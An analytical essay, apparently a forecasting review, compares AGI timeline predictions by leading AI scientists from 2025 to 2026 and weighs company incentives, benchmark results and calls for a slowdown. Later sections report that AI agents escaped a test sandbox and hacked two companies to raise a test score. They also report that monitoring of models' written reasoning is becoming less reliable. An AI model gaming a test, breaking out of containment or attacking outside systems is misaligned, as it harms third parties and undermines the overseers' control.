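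Pachocki told Nature that he was one of OpenAI's sceptics when he joined in 2017, and had thought AGI was much further away. He changed his mind because of what the models could already do. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*, he said he saw evidence that they could discover new insights, and called what they did "a form of reasoning", though not necessarily the human form.

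By September, when Pachocki and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recorded *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025) for the investment firm a16z, building an automated researcher had become the company's larger goal. In a livestream with Pachocki on 28 October, the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might totally fail to meet these goals, and neither man gave a probability of success.

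Pachocki made one forecast of his own on the livestream, that superintelligence might be less than a decade away. He argued that models could already work on problems that take people about five hours, and that OpenAI could extend this by improving its algorithms and letting models think for longer. He said it would be worth devoting a whole data centre to one important scientific question. His forecast meant only that superintelligence was possible by 2035. Sutskever and Leike had said in 2023 that it could arrive by 2030, so OpenAI's public position had become, if anything, slightly more cautious.

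### Sutskever's argument from poor generalization

Sutskever gave the widest range of the year. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November, Patel asked when he expected a system that "can learn as well as a human" and becomes superhuman as a result. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20," and confirmed that he meant years.

He chose this event because he considers AGI a misleading target. The term arose in reaction to narrow systems such as chess programs, and it suggests a machine that can do everything as soon as it is built. By that standard "a human being is not an AGI", because people start out knowing little and learn on the job. He imagined a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

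Sutskever began by asking why models did very well on hard tests when their economic effect lagged far behind and they made mistakes that no competent person would make. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second. Kaplan had noted the gap between test results and economic effect in his slides, calling it probably the most compelling reason to doubt rapid progress.

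Sutskever's explanation was that models generalize "dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to others. He said companies hide this, mostly by accident, when they design training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he said today's models are like the first, but even more extreme.

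Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning than AI models, not just more built-in knowledge. He accepted that evolution helps people learn vision and movement quickly, because our ancestors needed both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these did not exist until recently. This supports his conclusion but does not prove it, because mathematics may draw on older abilities such as language and spatial reasoning.

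Sutskever disagreed with LeCun, who had calculated that a young child takes in far more data than a language model. Sutskever thought that a five-year-old sees rather little, because most of it is the inside of the same house, but he remembered recognizing cars at that age well enough to drive. They agree that children learn something that models don't. LeCun thinks models need the right kind of data and a design that can use it, while Sutskever thinks they need a better way of learning from any data.

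Sutskever thought poor generalization was a more fundamental problem than the training signal. In current reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score. A value function estimates along the way whether things are going well, which would let the model learn sooner, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. He expected value functions to make training more efficient, but said that anything they achieve is also possible without them, only more slowly.

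He did not think more scale would solve it either. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, and did not believe that another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but said in the same answer that they would continue to improve. Three days later he clarified on X that progress would not stall but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

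Kaplan would presumably reply that a machine can learn a thousand times less efficiently than a person and still become more capable if it has a thousand times more practice. Later results in mathematics give this view some support. According to 80,000 Hours, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of which had been open for decades. Models that generalize poorly can evidently still surpass human experts. But mathematics has checkable answers and any amount of practice material, so Sutskever's view allows for success there. Whether the same approach works for a job with few examples and slow feedback, such as running a company, is less clear.

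Critics of the interview complained that Sutskever never explained why his range was 5 to 20 years rather than 2 to 10 or 50 to 200. When Patel asked how to build a machine that learns like a person, Sutskever said he had many opinions but that "circumstances make it hard to discuss in detail". He cited human learning as evidence that it can be done, though he cautioned that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think. Human learning does not indicate how long researchers will take to reproduce it.

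The objection is fair. His argument supports a wide range, because nobody can predict when a discovery will happen, but it doesn't support these particular numbers. He also didn't say how confident he was in them. If we treat the range as the 10% and 90% points of a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of 5 × 20, or ten years, which means late 2035. On that curve, the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 is under 2%, while Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by then. Most people can learn an unfamiliar job, so the forecasts are hard to reconcile unless Legg would count as minimal AGI a system that learns much less efficiently than people.

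LeCun also argued throughout the year that something was missing from current AI. Unlike in 2015, he gave a timetable for the research, though it lengthened during the year. In January he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that better designs would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years. In March he told Nvidia's developer conference that within three to five years researchers might have systems that learn abstract models of the world and plan with them, at least on a small scale, and could then scale them up to human level. In November he said at a Financial Times event in London that finding the new approach might take five to ten years, and that he expected the progress that followed to take longer than people think.

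### Kaplan, Legg and Schulman in December

In an interview the Guardian published on 2 December, Kaplan said that between 2027 and 2030 people would have to decide whether to let AI systems train their successors without human direction, which would be a form of recursive self-improvement. He called this the biggest decision people would have to make about AI, because it could lead to very rapid progress or to a loss of control. These dates were not a revision of the AGI forecast he had made in April. The choice would arise once systems could do the training, which could happen before or after they reached human level at other work. He also said AI would be able to do most white-collar work in two to three years, so his forecast for knowledge work had hardly changed since April.

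Legg repeated his 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, and described how he would test for it. The Decoder reported that he would give a system a full range of typical human cognitive tasks and, if it passed, let teams of people with access to every detail of the system search for weaknesses for months. The system would count as minimal AGI only if they found none. This would rule out a model that does well on tests but fails at simple things, which was Sutskever's complaint. Because the search would take months, a system built in 2028 might not qualify until 2029.

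Legg and Hassabis, who work for the same company, seem to disagree because they define AGI differently. Hassabis's AGI must be capable of scientific invention, which Legg requires only of full AGI. Legg's dates for full AGI, about 2031 to 2034, fall within Hassabis's window of 2030 to 2035. Legg also co-wrote a long DeepMind paper on AGI safety, published in April. In it, according to Fortune (2025), the timelines are "highly uncertain", but it is "plausible" that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030.

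Schulman would not commit to a date for AGI in an interview that the coding company Cursor published in December. He said engineers tend to underestimate how long their projects take, as the developers of self-driving cars had done, so AGI might take longer than people expected. But he also found it convincing that AI would speed up its own development, which could make AGI arrive sooner. He didn't know how much AI would help, or how much the need for people to understand the work would slow it down. He did not withdraw his 2024 median estimate of about five years for AI to replace him in his job.

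### Do early dates serve the companies?

A scientist who says that AGI is near makes an AI company look more valuable, so the forecasts may be partly advertising. The differences between companies offer some support for this. Anthropic, which depends on outside investors, had the earliest forecasts of 2025. Fortune noted that DeepMind's "plausible by 2030" was slightly later than the dates from other leading laboratories, and DeepMind belongs to Google, which can pay for research from its advertising revenue. The academic researchers and others in the 2023 survey, most of whom had no AI company to promote, gave even later dates.

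Sutskever's commercial interest could explain his claim that current methods fall short, but not the long upper end of his range. If more computing power were enough, a small laboratory like SSI could hardly compete with OpenAI or Google, whereas a missing idea might come from anywhere. He pointed out that the first transformers needed no more than 64 chips. But he also said the system SSI was trying to build might take until 2045, which is longer than most investors would want to wait. SSI had no product to sell, had raised $3 billion, and was seeking more money at a valuation of $32 billion.

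LeCun's case is stronger evidence against the objection. For most of 2025 he worked for Meta, which was spending billions of dollars and hiring researchers from its rivals to build better language models, yet he said publicly that such models would not reach human-level intelligence. His new company gains if he is right, but he had already held much the same view for a decade, so he more likely started the company because of his beliefs than adopted them to help it.

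Legg's forecast was public in 2009, before DeepMind existed. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis recalling that in 2010 Legg expected AGI to take 20 years. DeepMind's later need for money, and then Google's share price, cannot have produced that date, but they could have made it easier for him to keep it. An employee with doubts would have had little reason to publish them.

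In December, Hassabis gave a later date for AGI than he had in January, a change that is hard to explain as advertising. Google's Gemini had by then made such progress that OpenAI declared a "code red", according to Axios, and an early date would have drawn even more attention to Gemini.

The seven are still a skewed sample. People who think AGI is centuries away rarely found companies to build it, and investors rarely back those who do. Chief scientists at such companies would therefore lean towards early dates even if they all said exactly what they believed.

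## Forecasts made in 2026 and the first target to fall due

Hassabis brought his AGI forecast forward by about four years during 2026. In December 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he said two to three. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built its automated research intern on time. On the same day, Pachocki published an essay saying he expected and hoped that AI companies would slow down.

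| Date (2026) | Speaker and post | Event | Timing given | Arrival window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Mar | Pachocki, chief scientist, OpenAI | Highly capable models | "We aren't that far away" | None |
| Apr | Hassabis, chief executive, Google DeepMind | AGI | Very good chance within five years | Probably by early 2031 |
| May | Hassabis, same post | AGI | Could come in four years or sooner | Possible by 2030 |
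| May | Jack Clark, co-founder, Anthropic | AI research without human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Better than even odds by 2028 |
| Jun | Hassabis, same post | AGI | Three to five years, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| 5 Aug | Hassabis, chief scientist, Alphabet | AGI | "Close at hand" | None |
| 6 Sep | Pachocki, same post | Recursive self-improvement | Current progress could lead to it | None |
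| 6 Sep | OpenAI (target) | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not a forecast |
| Oct | Hassabis, chief scientist, Alphabet | AGI | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The forecasts that Kaplan, Legg and Sutskever made in 2025 are not yet due, but results from 2026 are relevant to all three. Kaplan's range for human-level AI starts in April 2027, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, and Sutskever's range starts in late 2030.

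### Hassabis returns to an early date

In April, Hassabis said there was a very good chance of AGI within five years and named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May, he said it could take four years or less, citing his growing confidence that the industry was on the right technical path, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In June, at Stanford, he said three to five years, give or take a year. He added that in ten years people would realize they had been standing in the "foothills of the singularity", according to the transcript published by McDowell (2026). The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI starts to change the world too fast for anyone to predict what follows.

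In August, Alphabet, Google's parent company, made Hassabis its chief scientist and the chair of Google DeepMind, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory. Hassabis said AGI was "close at hand" and that giving up daily management would let him concentrate on its broader development, according to *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

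Demis Hassabis gave the forecast of two to three years in an October interview with The Wall Street Journal. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* quotes him as saying, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." The middle of his window had moved from mid-2033 to spring 2029. The new window falls within the 2028 to 2030 range he gave in January 2025 and had dropped by March of that year. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets report longer ranges from early 2026, so Hassabis's forecasts may not have moved as steadily as the table suggests.

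Hassabis still defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and he expected it to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026). He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The test would be hard to run fairly because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of intelligence.

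It is less clear why he changed his mind. In December he suspected that AGI would need one or two more big breakthroughs. His confidence in the technical path could mean that researchers had since made one, or that he no longer thought them necessary. 澎湃新闻 attributes the new date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. In February, Isomorphic reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to other molecules in the hardest cases. This is weak evidence of progress toward AGI because the system, like Deep Blue, is specialized.

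An early date also suited Google better than it had in December. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the August reorganization followed model delays and a string of prominent departures. However, Hassabis had already shortened his forecast in the spring.

### How Pachocki tells an intern from a researcher

About six months before the September deadline, Pachocki explained on the podcast Unsupervised Learning how he would recognize OpenAI's two targets, an intern and a fully automated researcher. He said they differ in how long the system can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). An intern could test a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way. He did not expect any system in 2026 to cope with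 an instruction like "Go solve alignment". He thought OpenAI already had the pieces for the intern and mostly had to put them together.

He also said his timelines for highly capable models had shortened, though he gave no year. Part of his evidence was that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, now wrote most of the company's code. The rest came from a challenge called First Proof, in which mathematicians released unpublished problems from their own research and allowed a week to solve them. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate. He said he had seen the model produce ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to come up with in a week or two.

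OpenAI's chief scientist trusted the models less with design than with experiments. In an interview reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 20 March 2026), he said that AI could finish over a weekend experiments that used to take him a week to code. But he would not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*.

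On the podcast he also addressed the worry that reinforcement learning works only where a computer can check the result. A mathematical problem that takes a year has a checkable solution, but nobody can check the first day's work in the same way. He therefore thinks that long tasks and tasks without clear answers are difficult for the same reason, and that models need to learn to judge partial progress in both. If he is right, training on long mathematical problems should also help with law or medicine. He said OpenAI had seen encouraging signs in more general fields but gave no figures.

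### The research intern

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the target, meaning that its agents could do clearly specified research jobs, some of them worth a few days of an expert's time, with a person in charge. It published these figures about its own research staff:

- In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.
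- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.
- Researchers who run experiments were each running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.
- People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.
- High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

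The first figure measures how long agents run. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every human day. But an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or do in one hour what takes a person a day, so the figure could be too high or too low as a measure of output.

Even if agents do a large amount of useful work, research may not speed up proportionally. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and agents make it ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it goes 1.8 times as fast. Agents that wrote code instantly would only double its speed. OpenAI made the same point in general terms, warning that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that computing power is another limit. It believed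 that agents were meaningfully accelerating research but did not say by how much. The rise in experiments does not show how much either, since OpenAI's computing power had also grown.

The intervention rate is more useful because it bears on Pachocki's own criterion of how long a system can work alone. A rough estimate for longer tasks can be made by treating the four-to-eight-hour tasks as six hours long and assuming that an intervention is equally likely in every hour. If half of these tasks had no intervention, the share for 24-hour tasks, or three working days, would be one half to the fourth power, about 6%. OpenAI's figure implies slightly less than that. The estimate may be too low, since researchers may step in because they have a better idea, not because the agent is stuck. OpenAI's figure also covers six months in which the agents were improving.

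OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so frequent interventions do not mean that the company missed its target. Its claim is weaker for tasks of a few days, which the definition includes, because its written account gives no success rate for them. Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. An AI classifier also judged whether the agents had succeeded. Outsiders cannot confirm from these numbers that OpenAI built what it described, though it may well have done so.

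OpenAI reported strong progress towards its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That leaves 18 months for agents to go from well-defined tasks to larger projects, a bigger step up from the intern than the interval suggests. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and an automated researcher would have to take over part of that work.

### Forecasts that depend on a decision

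In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that AI could keep advancing at its current speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He added that, if development continued on its current path, the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those since 2023, and that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development. He didn't give a date or a probability. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary on LessWrong, shortened his forecast to an expectation of recursive self-improvement in a few years, leaving out the word "could" and the condition about the current path.

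He also gave a reason to care less about the date of AGI: to be very useful or very dangerous, AI doesn't have to match every human ability and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A system might transform AI research while being unable to do ordinary office work reliably, and someone watching only for AGI would miss that more important event.

Pachocki thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read their written reasoning. He reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. He wanted governments or outside auditors to enforce safety standards, and laboratories to slow down voluntarily until those standards existed.

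This complicates forecasting. Suppose a scientist gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028 if companies continue at full speed, and a 20% chance if they slow down. If a slowdown is as likely as not, the overall chance is 35%. The scientist could honestly give any of these three numbers as a forecast, so a listener has to know which one the scientist means. If companies slow down and 2028 passes without AGI, nobody will learn whether the 50% was right. Legg's forecasts had always excluded disasters such as nuclear war, which a forecaster has no influence over, but Pachocki helps decide how fast OpenAI proceeds.

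OpenAI had already paused some of its work. On 21 July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

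A second restriction shows that a limited slowdown may achieve little. On 7 August, OpenAI moved work on its new Astra model to more secure systems, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59%, but its use for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly switched to other models, so a pause would have to cover most of a company's research to change a forecast much.

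It is also uncertain how far Pachocki would go in slowing down. He thought the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn found this hard to reconcile with Pachocki's support for a slowdown. The two positions are compatible if the defensive systems come first, but a company that feels threatened by its rivals' models could use the same argument to put off a slowdown indefinitely.

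### Who signed the July letter

Several of the forecasters had already signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July in which employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Schulman and Pachocki are the first two names in a copy of the public list made that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The list had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Willison (2026) also names Sutskever as a signatory, and SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too.

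People could sign the statement without forecasting when AGI would arrive. Sutskever, for example, could support it while keeping his range of 5 to 20 years, since international agreements take years to negotiate. OpenAI endorsed the effort on the grounds that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Still, the signatories evidently considered the matter urgent enough to raise in public, and they included Schulman, who had declined to give a date for AGI in December.

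In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. This is more demanding than OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated researcher that would still work under human supervision. Clark's forecast fits Kaplan's, which is that people will have to decide sometime from 2027 to 2030 whether to let AI train its successors. But if companies had the technology by 2028 and chose to keep people involved, what Clark forecast would not happen, even though he had judged the technology correctly.

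### Mathematical proofs and freelance work

In 2025 Pachocki predicted that AI would produce original research by the end of the decade, and it did so in 2026, more than three years before that deadline. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

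The Remote Labor Index covers more ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They give AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

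Mazeika and colleagues' 2.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.026 and Anthropic's 41.3% to odds of 0.70, a 27-fold increase in the odds in about a year. Another 27-fold increase over the following year would bring the score to about 95%. The trend may well slow down because the remaining projects are probably harder than those AI can already do, but Legg's forecast of 2028 would look reasonable even if it slowed somewhat.

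Neither result shows how close minimal AGI is, because Legg's definition concerns what most people can typically do. Hardly anyone can prove a famous conjecture, and most people lack the professional skills to complete most of the freelance projects. An AI system could therefore score 90% on the index and still fail Legg's test, if the teams searching for weaknesses found an everyday task it couldn't do. The proofs do give a reason to question his dates for full AGI, because AI has already made some of the exceptional achievements he reserved for that stage. If the remaining work is mainly fixing ordinary weaknesses, full AGI could follow minimal AGI much sooner than the three to six years he expects.

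The freelance results matter more for Sutskever's view than the proofs do, because that view already allows for success in mathematics. Freelance projects vary widely, and a person has to judge the result. The rise in the index suggests that the gap he was trying to explain, between models' test scores and their economic usefulness, has narrowed a great deal.

The index score does not refute Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people, because the index does not measure how much training the models needed. Developers may have covered more kinds of work in training, which would raise the score even if the models learned no more efficiently than before. A better test would give a model and a person the same short introduction to an unfamiliar job and compare them after a week. On the podcast, Pachocki argued that models can already learn from what they read while working,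 and that larger models and more reinforcement learning will make them better at it. Sutskever expects that even those improved models will lack something important.

Pachocki's essay supports Sutskever in one respect. Pachocki acknowledged that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, and that researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalization. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had obeyed one limit, a ban on manipulating people, but ignored the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.
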